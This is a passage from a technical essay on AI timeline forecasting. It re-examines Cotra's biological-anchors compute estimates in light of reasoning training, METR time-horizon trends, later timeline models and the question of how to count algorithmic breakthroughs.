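The rows of the table use different units. A subjective second, defined by how much a person processes in that time, is roughly three tokens, since Cotra equates GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens with about 3,000 years of human reading. The 6 × 10^15 tokens are therefore about 2 × 10^15 subjective seconds, three times the amount in her formula. At 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, they require 2 × 10^31 FLOP, close enough to the table's 10^31. Treating each token as a full second would give 6 × 10^31 FLOP, three times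 the correct figure.

The choice of unit matters far more for longer horizons. Under the medium-horizon hypothesis, the model works for nearly nine hours before it gets one useful piece of feedback, and a person could read about 100,000 tokens in that time. Hoffmann and colleagues measured models that get feedback on every token, so their ratio could mean that a model needs 20 tokens of experience per parameter or 20 pieces of feedback per parameter.

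If data is counted in tokens, the horizon drops out and the medium-horizon run needs about 2 × 10^31 FLOP. If it is counted in units of feedback, the run needs nine times as many data points as Cotra's formula gives, and her median rises from 3 × 10^34 to about 3 × 10^35 FLOP. If better algorithms halve the compute required every two years, they would take more than six years to offset that increase. The two estimates differ by about four orders of magnitude, and experiments on next-token prediction can't show which is right.

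## Reasoning training under these tests

Reasoning training became prominent in 2024, four years after Cotra's report. It starts from a base model, a language model that has learned only to predict text, and rewards the model for reaching correct answers after writing out its reasoning.

### Training on checked answers

Each round of training uses problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths questions with known results or coding tasks with unit tests (short programs that test whether code works). The model writes several solutions to each problem, often 8 or 16. The checker gives a solution a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, regardless of the intermediate steps. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make the successful solutions more likely and the failed ones less likely.

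GRPO, a common algorithm, weights each solution by subtracting the average reward of all solutions to the same problem from its own reward, then dividing by the standard deviation. If two of eight solutions are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct solution gets a weight of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The base model therefore has to succeed occasionally before this training can help.

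The trained model also uses more computation to answer each question, because it writes a long chain of reasoning first, and each token requires another pass through the network. Developers can offer one model at several effort levels, which differ in how long it reasons.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's 2024 model o1 as one of the first large-scale uses of reinforcement learning for reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, released in 2025 by a Chinese lab, was the first model with downloadable weights to match or surpass o1. DeepSeek also showed that the training can start directly from a base model, without first training the model to imitate example solutions.

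Developers soon moved resources towards reasoning training. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) presents GPT-4.5 as a further scale-up of pre-training, separate from the company's reasoning models. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI then trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on the later stages of training for a smaller model. By 2026, reasoning training was standard for frontier models, including agents that use tools to work through long tasks.

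### What Cotra sketched in 2020

Part 3 of Cotra's report describes something similar for code. In July 2020, language models were already completing lines for programmers. Cotra suggested improving them with short-horizon reinforcement learning, rewarding code that compiles, runs without errors and passes unit tests, some of which the model might write itself. She also included ratings from human reviewers and edits from collaborators, and proposed training a second model to combine all these signals into a reward. Later developers often found that they could use the test results directly as the reward.

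Her idea of chaining short reasoning steps had a second stage, in which the model learns to imitate the result of the whole chain directly. AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for board games, had learned similarly, by searching through possible moves and then imitating what the search found. Reasoning training rewards the whole chain instead of teaching individual steps, but it also uses a long series of small steps to solve a problem the model can't solve in one.

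Cotra wanted such techniques to shorten the effective horizon, and a run by Yue and colleagues shows how they can. The researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters for 450 steps. Each step used 128 problems with eight solutions per problem, for a total of about 460,000 solutions. A solution could be up to 8,192 tokens long. At three tokens per subjective second, a solution of that length is about 45 minutes of experience for one piece of feedback, which falls in Cotra's medium-horizon band.

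For a model of that size, Cotra's formula gives about 1.3 × 10^11 data points, nearly 300,000 times as many as the run used. The run could succeed with so few because the model had already learned most of what it needed from predicting text. If pre-training supplied all the formula's data points at one second each, adding 460,000 solutions of 45 minutes each would raise the average horizon by only about 1%. This matches one of three possibilities Cotra described for how skills of different lengths combine, in which text prediction uses almost all the compute and only a little further training is needed.

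The example is much less informative about a transformative model because the problems were competition maths with known answers. It doesn't show how many long episodes a model would need to learn an unfamiliar profession.

### Computation the requirement leaves out

Cotra's requirement is for training compute, and it assumes a particular amount of compute to run the model, centred on 10^16 FLOP per subjective second. Reasoning models make it possible to trade training compute and inference compute against each other, and this trade-off can enter her formula in two ways.

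Suppose a model that writes ten tokens of reasoning for every token of its answer is about as capable as a model ten times larger that answers immediately. A developer could keep runtime compute at 10^16 FLOP and shrink the model from 3 × 10^14 parameters to 3 × 10^13. Pre-training doesn't require the extra reasoning, so each second of text takes a tenth as much compute, and the smaller model needs 6.3 times less data. Training compute falls about 63-fold, and the formula can represent the change as a smaller model.

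Alternatively, the developer could keep the model at its original size and add the reasoning. Training compute would stay almost the same and the model would become more capable, but each answer would cost about ten times as much to produce. The affordability comparison leaves out this higher running cost because it covers only whether somebody can pay for the training run.

That omission matters when people use a model heavily. For example, a lab might be able to reach the same ability with either a $10 billion training run and a running cost of 10 cents per task, or a $1 billion run and $1 per task. The second route saves $9 billion on training but costs 90 cents more per task, so it becomes more expensive after 10 billion tasks. A model that transformed the economy would pass that number quickly, but Cotra's comparison would still show the second route as ten times closer.

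The extra cost may not last long. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year. Better algorithms alone contributed about a threefold annual reduction. At the overall rates, a tenfold increase in running cost would be offset in 12 to 17 months. Inference computation may therefore delay a capability's widespread use by a year or two but have little effect on when it is first demonstrated.

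### A tenfold gain, give or take a factor of ten

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* measures the improvement from reasoning training as a compute-equivalent gain. It fits an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores of OpenAI's earlier GPT models as a function of pre-training compute. It then finds the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score and divides it by the estimated compute for GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, the gain was about ninefold. The reasoning models probably used less than 20% more training compute than the models they were built on.

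A comparison of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave a gain of between 1 and 100 times, with a central estimate of 10. Users could turn off the newer model's extended reasoning, so the comparison could also separate the effect of training from that of computation at use. The two contributed about equally, or a factor of roughly 3.2 each if the total is 10. But even with extended reasoning off, the newer model wrote two to three times as many tokens as the older one, so part of the gain attributed to training came from longer answers.

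The philosopher Toby Ord argues in his summaries on *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* that most of the recent gains in reasoning come from using more compute each time the model runs, and that reinforcement learning scales much worse than pre-training. Epoch AI's even split doesn't rule out that larger share, because it is based on one pair of models and on the guess that they differ mainly in reasoning training.

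The estimate has other weaknesses. Pre-training methods also improved between the GPT models on the curve, so the estimate overstates the effect of compute and understates the gain from reasoning. The largest gains correspond to training runs that nobody could carry out, because there isn't enough text. The benchmarks also favour questions with checkable answers, where reasoning training should help most. On about 10% of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined, reasoning models did no better than their predecessors. They were barely better at guessing where a photograph was taken or at writing fiction.

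GPT-4.5 provides a partial check on how the older approach performs with more compute. Both o1 and the small o3-mini outperformed it on AidanBench, a test of open-ended creative answers, although GPT-4.5 probably used more training compute. This comparison is more direct than estimating a hypothetical model's performance from a curve, but it covers only one test.

Epoch AI considers the gain from reasoning training plausibly larger than the transformer's on these benchmarks. Gundlach and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that ranking. They extrapolated that the transformer's gain over recurrent networks was 77-fold at 2017 compute budgets and 352-fold at 2023 budgets. However, those figures are based on error in predicting text, so they don't show how reasoning training and the transformer compare on exam questions.

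### Whether the base model could already do it

One way to apply the reach test is to spend more compute on the base model by letting it try a problem many times. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

**pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k**

Suppose a base model solves a problem 1% of the time and reasoning training raises that to 50%. The base model needs 69 attempts for a 50% chance of at least one success. Reasoning training therefore cuts the inference compute needed 69-fold, if the solutions are equally long and somebody can recognise the correct one. If the base model's chance is exactly zero, no number of attempts is enough, so the reduction has no finite value.

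Yue and colleagues ran this comparison on base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, using maths, coding and visual reasoning problems and up to 1,024 attempts each. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models usually caught up and overtook them after tens or hundreds. For the 450-step run, the results on held-out maths problems were:

| Model | Solved in one attempt | Solved in 256 attempts |
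|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The base model matches the trained model's one-attempt score in fewer than 256 attempts, so the gain on this measure is less than 256-fold. On 30 problems from a 2024 American maths competition, the base model solved 23 at least once. A trained version solved 19 of those 23 and none of the other seven. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, without teaching it new kinds of reasoning. Distillation from a stronger model did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

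Lucky guesses don't explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest grade-school maths problems the base model had answered, and found at least one with valid reasoning for 24 out of 25. Code that passes all its unit tests is also very hard to produce by guessing, and the coding results followed the same pattern. Their data do contain exceptions to the rule that base models eventually overtake trained ones. Of the 20 individually listed coding problems that the trained model solved, the base model solved all but one. On MATH500, an easier benchmark, models trained with each of the six algorithms they compared still had a slight lead over the base model at 256 attempts.

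### Replies from longer and more careful training

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model's score at 256 attempts can fall even when the model has gained new abilities. (RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is the technical name for this training.) If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, it has a nearly 100% chance of solving it at least once in 256. More training on that problem can barely raise this chance, but it makes the model's solutions less varied, so the model may no longer solve some other problem that it used to solve only rarely.

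In their experiment, training from the fifth to the twentieth pass through the data raised the one-attempt score on two hard benchmarks only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the 256-attempt score fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, but more problems went from solvable to unsolved. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems that the model had failed eight times out of eight, the 256-attempt score rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. All those attempts had failed, so the training must have worked by steering the model away from its usual mistakes.

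Other replies recommend longer training. According to *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), Liu and colleagues argue in their ProRL work that prolonged reinforcement learning extends what a model can solve and keeps it ahead of its base model. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) finds evidence for both sides. Training a small model for 2,000 steps past an apparent plateau raised its accuracy from 30% to 41%. But in a separate test, a base model with 1.5 billion parameters solved all 29 problems that training had fixed when it was given 64 attempts at each.

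*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) suggests that developers should separate three effects that a single reward mixes together: keeping rare solutions, making known solutions more reliable, and discovering new ones. Ordinary training mainly makes known solutions more reliable. On the current evidence, discovery happens but accounts for a small part of the gain in these experiments. The experiments all use small models and little training by the standards of frontier labs, and Yue and colleagues left open whether much larger runs would overtake the base model at any number of attempts.

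The disagreement matters less for the reach test than it seems. A base model that fails a problem 256 times may still be able to solve it. If its chance of success is one in 10,000 per attempt, it will fail all 256 attempts about 97% of the time, but it would probably succeed at least once in 10,000 attempts. Yue and colleagues note that even picking tokens at random would eventually produce a correct solution, so the reach test also needs a limit on compute.

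A model with 7 billion parameters uses about 1.4 × 10^13 FLOP to write 1,000 tokens, so a limit of 10^41 FLOP allows roughly 7 × 10^27 attempts. The base model would fail this version of the test only on extremely hard problems. With a practical limit of a few thousand attempts, solving the problems that Chen and colleagues saw become solvable might count as a new ability.

Repeated sampling also needs a way to pick out the correct solution. Unit tests can do that for code, but a user who asks a question with an unknown answer may get 200 wrong solutions and one right one, with no way to tell which is right. Reasoning training is valuable partly because the model learns to give the right answer without a checker. If a developer uses a checker to collect correct solutions and then trains the model on them, the "old method" has become a simple form of reasoning training.

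### Two-hour tasks

Maths problems are short, and the case for an unlimited gain is stronger for longer tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes on tasks that the model is expected to complete 50% of the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and puts GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes.

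METR's GPT-5 evaluation also includes a chart of how horizons grow with spending per task. GPT-4o's curve appears to level off at about ten minutes. If so, GPT-5 has only a modest advantage on ten-minute tasks and may cost more there, but GPT-4o cannot match it on two-hour tasks at any level of spending. The gain from newer methods would then be small, large or infinite depending on the length of the task.

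A flat curve is weaker evidence than this suggests, because it only shows what happens when an agent spends longer on one attempt. Making many separate attempts and using a checker to identify a successful one could work better. A model that completes a two-hour task 5% of the time needs 14 attempts for a 50% chance of at least one success, even if working longer on each attempt doesn't help.

Such averages can mislead too. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third and gets mixed results on the rest. If GPT-4o's results are split similarly, its occasional successes come from a few easier tasks, and more attempts at the others would not help. But METR usually runs each task only six times. An agent with a 10% chance of success fails six times in a row more often than not, so six failures don't show that the chance is zero.

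Even if there is a true limit on what GPT-4o can do with more running compute, the compute-equivalent gain wouldn't be infinite, because it measures how much more *training* compute the older approach would need. Before reasoning models, horizons were growing about threefold a year, according to *METR Time Horizons* (2026). The increase from GPT-4o's ten minutes to GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes is 13.7-fold, which would take about 2.4 years at that pace. GPT-5 came out 15 months after GPT-4o, roughly 1.1 years ahead of that trend. If effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, those 1.1 years correspond to a compute-equivalent gain of about 15, not far from Epoch AI's estimate of 10.

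This calculation is rough because it assumes the older trend would have continued without reasoning training, and because GPT-5 also benefited from better data and other improvements. But it shows that the same measurements can imply an infinite gain in running compute and a moderate gain in training compute.

### How much of the horizon trend is extra spending

Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* uses the same METR chart to estimate what longer horizons cost. For each model, he divides the spending needed to reach a horizon by the length of that horizon. GPT-5 costs about $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour for two-hour tasks, which matches his figure for a human software engineer. OpenAI's o3 costs $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Ord concludes that unsustainable growth in inference compute drives part of the horizon trend.

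Ord suspects that the prices for the OpenAI models, which were estimated from o1's, are several times too high. His method probably adds to the overstatement. He divides the budget allowed for every task by the model's measured horizon, but that horizon depends partly on successes at much longer tasks, which need a large budget. The result is therefore higher than the typical hourly cost of a successful task of the horizon's length. This makes the evidence that agents' hourly costs are rising weak, though inference compute clearly contributes to what agents can do.

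A later METR chart in Ord's appendix shows that o1 does better than o3 and GPT-5 when all three are limited to few tokens. Newer reasoning models can be worse than older ones with few tokens and much better with many, so a single multiplier can describe the gain only at a stated token budget per task.

### Where the five tests disagree

Reasoning training counts as an improvement under the descent test. It uses transformers, gradient descent and a family of reinforcement learning algorithms that dates from 1992, and most of the model's knowledge comes from ordinary pre-training.

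Under the effort test, reasoning training belongs in the 2020 baseline. Researchers had working versions in 2024, within the two to five years Cotra allowed, and she had already described the main ingredients. They would probably have found it sooner with the enormous compute in her thought experiment, because their base models would have been good enough to learn from their own successes. By this test, a forecaster who adds Epoch AI's tenfold gain to later progress counts that gain twice.

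That dependence on a good base model suggests reasoning training fails the constancy test. If a model solves a type of problem 0.1% of the time, it has less than a 1% chance of producing a correct solution in eight attempts, so nearly every round is wasted. At 10%, the chance is 57%. The gain should therefore be near zero for weak models and grow as pre-training improves, at least until the problems become too easy. Epoch AI's estimates come from models of roughly one generation, so they are not yet enough to measure this growth, and applying the factor of 10 to a run of 3 × 10^34 FLOP would be a guess.

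The result of the trend test depends on what the forecaster measures. Measured in compute, the tenfold gain is only about two years of normal progress. Growth in time horizons changed more noticeably, from about threefold a year before 2024 to about tenfold a year, though Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, did not count this as a paradigm shift. Progress after the first reasoning models looks incremental again. METR's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report* gives that model a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and calls it an on-trend improvement over GPT-5.

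The faster growth may be temporary. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute. If reinforcement learning starts at 20% of the cost of pre-training, making it five times larger raises the total cost of training by only 67%. The next fivefold increase triples the total. Measurements may not show when the slowdown comes. Since May 2026, METR has warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the current set has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and METR timed people on only five of them.

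Under the reach test, reasoning training counts as an improvement for maths and coding problems that small base models can solve within a few hundred attempts. For long tasks, the result is uncertain if the old method is allowed only more running compute, but reasoning training probably still counts as an improvement if the old method is allowed more training compute.

These disagreements change the date in Cotra's model. Under her medium-horizon hypothesis, the training run becomes affordable in about 2045, after algorithms have reached their cap. If reasoning training counts as ordinary algorithmic progress, its tenfold gain is one of the three orders of magnitude the cap allows, so the date stays the same. If it shows that the 2020 requirement was ten times too high, the date moves about four years earlier, to 2041. If it means that medium-horizon tasks need only short-horizon training,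 the short-horizon hypothesis applies and the date moves to about 2037.

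## How later timeline models handle the line

In Cotra's 2020 report, any new method that TAI needed had to come before TAI. Cotra revised her forecast in 2022, and other forecasters then built models in which AI systems speed up AI research. In the later forecasts, AI researchers can find such a method once systems built with existing methods are doing much of the research.

### Cotra's 2022 update

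In 2022 Cotra put the chance of TAI at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of 2040. Two years earlier she had given 15% by 2036. Her most important reason for the change was a lower bar for what counts as transformative. She had been imagining a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. She now thought that automating most of machine learning research and engineering would be enough. If people working alone would need ten more years to build an AI scientist, AI that made the field ten times faster would cut that to one year.

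The lower bar also removed her main reason for expecting long horizons, which was that a transformative model would have to learn unfamiliar skills efficiently. By 2022 she had seen little evidence that developers could train this ability with less compute than she had thought. But a coding model might speed up AI research without this ability, by working on problems close to its training data. She still expected efficient learners eventually, perhaps through algorithms much better than gradient descent, but only after less efficient coding models had greatly sped up AI research.

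The compute requirement therefore fell without any new discovery. Cotra gave significant weight to a training run that simply scales a language model up to about the size of a brain, with a horizon of one subjective second. Under her central values from 2020, that run takes about 6 × 10^30 FLOP.

One reader objected that small changes to architectures and training algorithms are easy to search through, whereas inventing a much better learning algorithm looks more like an ordinary open problem in science. Another pointed out that compute, as well as labour, limits AI research, so adding automated researchers might help less than Cotra expected. Her argument still holds against the first objection if small changes alone can speed up the field manyfold, but the second makes such a speedup harder to achieve.

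Cotra still allowed for the possibility that existing methods would fail. Two more years of successful scaling modestly raised her confidence in the 80% she had given to the long-horizon hypothesis or a less demanding one. She did not add a term for a new method that arrives before TAI, and her forecast suggests that this omission matters. The probability of TAI rises by nearly four percentage points a year from 2036 to 2040 and then by one point a year until 2050, because she expected growth in training spending to slow.

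If TAI has not arrived by 2040, these numbers imply a 20% chance that it arrives in the following decade. The version of Lindy's Law that Alexander uses gives a 25% chance of another discovery as large as deep learning in that decade, if there was none between 2010 and 2040. Many such discoveries might not lead to TAI, but a forecast that included them would probably fall less steeply after 2040.

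### Research effort as an input

Davidson keeps Cotra's baseline, including the two to five years that 2020's experts have to experiment. He specifies that AGI comes from improving and scaling approaches within the current paradigm, and he counts every kind of algorithmic progress as effective compute. His median requirement for AI that can do all cognitive tasks is 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. AI that can do 20% of them, weighted by economic value, needs 10^32. That gap is four orders of magnitude, but he thinks anything from one to eight is plausible.

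Davidson's model replaces the fixed rate of algorithmic progress with one that depends on research effort. Davidson estimates that each doubling of cumulative research on AI software brings 1.25 doublings of efficiency. A thousandfold gain is about ten doublings, so it requires about eight doublings of cumulative research, a 256-fold increase. As AI systems automate research tasks, they contribute more of this research. Cotra's model and Davidson's use the same distribution for the compute requirement, but this feedback, larger budgets and more computation for running AI systems move the median date from 2053 to 2043.

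In a model like this, developers can make any discovery by doing enough research. That is a reasonable approximation if new paradigms mostly come from having more compute to experiment with, as Shulman argued. It works less well for an idea that researchers could miss for decades however many experiments they run.

Davidson makes some allowance for jumps after running the model. His simulations give a 10% chance that AI goes from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them in less than 0.8 years. In his own forecast, he lowers this 10th percentile to 0.3 years, partly because the simulations leave out some kinds of discontinuous progress. He also raises the 90th percentile from 12.5 years to 20, because the model ignores various delays.

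The framework has no setting for existing methods failing, because it assumes that some amount of compute would have been enough in 2020. A doubter can only raise the requirement, and doing so can bring forward a boom in AI investment. Suppose the doubter thinks that the hardest tasks need more compute but leaves the figure for 20% of tasks alone. The model uses the distance between those two points to place the easier tasks, so a wider gap lowers the compute needed for the easiest ones. AI then automates 6% of tasks sooner, and Davidson expects investors to "wake up" and spend much more at that point.

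GATE, a model of AI and the economy that Epoch AI released in 2025, has a similar structure. It sets the effective compute required for full automation, automates more tasks as effective compute grows, and converts research effort into better software. With its median settings, it projects full automation in 2034. As in Davidson's model, a forecaster who expects a new paradigm can either assume faster software progress or lower the requirement.

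### Extrapolating the length of tasks

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its scenario *AI 2027*, stopped using the brain to set the requirement. Its December 2025 model instead uses the trend in METR's measurements of time horizon. The forecaster guesses what time horizon an AI would need to be an *Automated Coder*, which could replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff, and the model extends the trend to that point. It then simulates AI improving at *research taste*, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, until AI can replace the human researchers too.

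The model relates time horizon to effective compute, defined as the training compute that today's training process would need to match a future system. It still uses a baseline like Cotra's, but moves it from 2020 to the present. If today's process could not produce an Automated Coder with any amount of compute, there would be no finite requirement, but extending the trend would still give one.

Extrapolation avoids some of the difficulties in Cotra's approach. Nobody has to decide whether reasoning training was an improvement or a new paradigm, because its effect is already in the measured horizons. But the forecaster has to decide which part of the trend to extend. Under the settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's developers, the Automated Coder arrives in 2029 if each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last. If every doubling is equally hard, it arrives in 2034, or in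 2030 if the horizon also doubles every four months, as it roughly has since developers began scaling up reinforcement learning.

The choice between 2030 and 2034 depends largely on how one classifies reasoning training. Kokotajlo leaned towards treating the faster growth as temporary, because developers could not keep expanding reinforcement learning at the same pace. Extending the four-month rate indefinitely assumes that gains of this size will keep coming. Kokotajlo also wondered whether to give new paradigms a yearly chance of changing the slope, which would have made that assumption explicit.

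The argument for doublings that get easier is that AI systems will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length. An ordinary exponential trend never reaches that point, so the horizon must eventually grow faster than exponentially. Easier doublings also make the required horizon less important. Going from GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes to three working years takes 11.4 doublings, and going to 125 working years takes 16.7, but the extra 5.3 doublings would take less time than they would on an exponential trend.

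If every doubling needs the same growth in effective compute, reaching the longer target takes an extra 5.4 times the growth needed for the first doubling. If each doubling needs 10% less growth than the one before, the longer target takes only an extra 1.3 times that amount, and even an infinite horizon takes only ten times that amount. These lower figures depend on the assumption that current methods, or their successors, will get past every obstacle on schedule.

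Like Davidson, the forecasters allow for failure outside the model. Eli Lifland, another of its developers, moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032 and his 90% mark from 2062 to 2085, mainly because of unknown flaws in the model and possible data shortages. Kokotajlo left a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050. He thought continual learning and learning from less data were the most plausible missing abilities, but that AI might automate research without either and then discover how to provide them.

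These adjustments cover much of what forecasters still disagree about. According to Astral Codex Ten, people who expect AGI later than the 2040s now mostly think the current paradigm will prove fruitless. A trend in time horizons can't show how likely that view is to be right, because the trend includes only results from methods that have worked so far.

The group's later updates changed both the model's settings and the trend it extrapolates. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder forward to mid-2028. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that perhaps no finite time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. They now prefer to extrapolate *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies.

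Their method estimates how quickly uplift minus one doubles. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI and the excess of 0.5 doubles every six months, the excess reaches 8 after two years, making engineers nine times as fast. Uplift is more directly relevant to the forecast than time horizon because it measures AI's effect on the work itself. But extrapolating it has the same weakness, because the measured doubling time depends on which discoveries fall within the measured period, and the future doubling time depends on whether similar ones follow.

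### Counting a breakthrough twice

A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the effective compute of the largest training run has to grow by eight orders of magnitude, and physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year. The forecaster can assume slow or fast algorithmic progress, and can also add a separate breakthrough worth three orders of magnitude.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Separate breakthrough | Years to close the gap |
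|---|---|---|
| 1.4× | None | 11.4 |
| 3× | None | 7.7 |
| 1.4× | 3 OOM | 7.1 |
| 3× | 3 OOM | 4.8 |

These figures are the number of orders of magnitude left divided by the number gained each year. At the slow rate, effective compute grows 3.6 × 1.4 = 5.04-fold a year, or 0.70 orders of magnitude, so the remaining eight take 8 ÷ 0.70 = 11.4 years. A breakthrough leaves only five, which take 7.1 years at the same rate.

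Whether the forecaster should add the breakthrough depends on where the rate came from. Suppose the rate was measured over nine years in which ordinary improvements gave a 1.4-fold gain each year and one discovery gave a 1,000-fold gain. The ordinary improvements compound to about 21-fold, so the total gain is about 21,000-fold, close to what Ho and colleagues' trend implies over nine years. Spread evenly, that is threefold a year, so the fast rate already includes one such breakthrough every nine years.

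A forecaster who uses the fast rate and adds a separate breakthrough gets a timeline of 4.8 years. Over that time, the fast rate already includes 1.6 orders of magnitude from averaged breakthroughs, and the separate one adds three more. Counting one breakthrough once gives 7.1 years, so the double counting makes the date 2.3 years earlier. Leaving breakthroughs out makes it 4.3 years later, which is a bigger error here.

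The two consistent forecasts, 7.1 and 7.7 years, are close, but their risks differ. If breakthroughs arrive at random, once every nine years on average, there is a 28% chance that none arrives within 11.4 years. The gap would then take 11.4 years to close, rather than the 7.7 years forecast at the smooth rate. Two early breakthroughs, however, would leave a gap of only two orders of magnitude, which ordinary progress and more compute could close in less than three years.

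Forecasters can make the same mistake with models that extend a capability trend. They might extend the rapid growth in time horizons since 2024 and also move the predicted date earlier to allow for another invention like reasoning training. The recent growth already reflects one such invention, so the adjustment is justified only if they expect such inventions to come more often than before.

### The forecasts of November 2026

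One reason to expect more frequent discoveries is that AI systems now do part of the research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, base their latest forecast on METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate. METR would not be surprised by any figure between 1.3 and 3, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone multiplies the pace of progress by about 1.7.

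All of the update's contributors now think a *superhuman AI researcher* will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. A company with such AI researchers would rather rely on them alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, whose earlier forecast was the soonest, had given even odds of it arriving before 2029.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, also draws on METR's investigation. She concludes that Anthropic has probably crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to the research. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

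METR's figure is for progress as a whole, but its effect on the forecast depends on which kind of progress AI speeds up. In the invented example, if AI makes both small algorithmic improvements and breakthroughs come 1.7 times faster, and the growth of physical compute doesn't change, the gap closes in 5.9 years instead of 7.7. If AI speeds up only the small improvements, the gap closes in 7.0 years. A forecaster who applies the same speed-up to both assumes that AI is as useful for finding new methods as for refining existing ones.

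### Can AI make the large discoveries?

Prime Intellect, an AI company, tested how well AI agents can improve a training recipe. The agents had to train a language model roughly as capable as GPT-2 to a fixed standard in as few steps as possible. The starting recipe took 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726, closing 82% of the gap in about nine days. None of the agents found a fundamentally new method, and all the ingredients of the best runs resembled ones already in the literature.

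This is good evidence that agents can make small improvements. The number of steps gave them a clear score, so they could try many variations and keep whatever helped. Researchers looking for a new paradigm have no such score at first. They have to choose which hypotheses to pursue, decide what evidence would settle a question, and recognise when an approach has failed and they should start again.

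The result is much weaker evidence that agents can't make large discoveries. Refining known techniques closed most of the gap, so the agents had little reason to look for anything else. A method whose gain grows with scale might also have performed worse than a well-tuned recipe on such a small model. Most human researchers would probably not have found a fundamentally new method in nine days on the same task either.

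Anthropic draws a similar line for its own models. According to The Decoder, the company says that Claude can handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts, and that people make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. If their share includes choosing which new approaches to pursue, it could still determine when the next large discovery comes.

People could make the large discoveries faster even if AI contributed only to the small ones. In Davidson's model, automating part of the work lets people concentrate on the rest. If AI did 90% of research tasks and the researchers moved to the other 10%, those remaining tasks would get ten times as much human effort. The benefit would be smaller if few of those researchers were good at finding new methods, or if they lacked the compute to test their ideas. But some benefit seems likely, so the seven years in the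 example, calculated as if breakthroughs came no faster than before, are probably too long.
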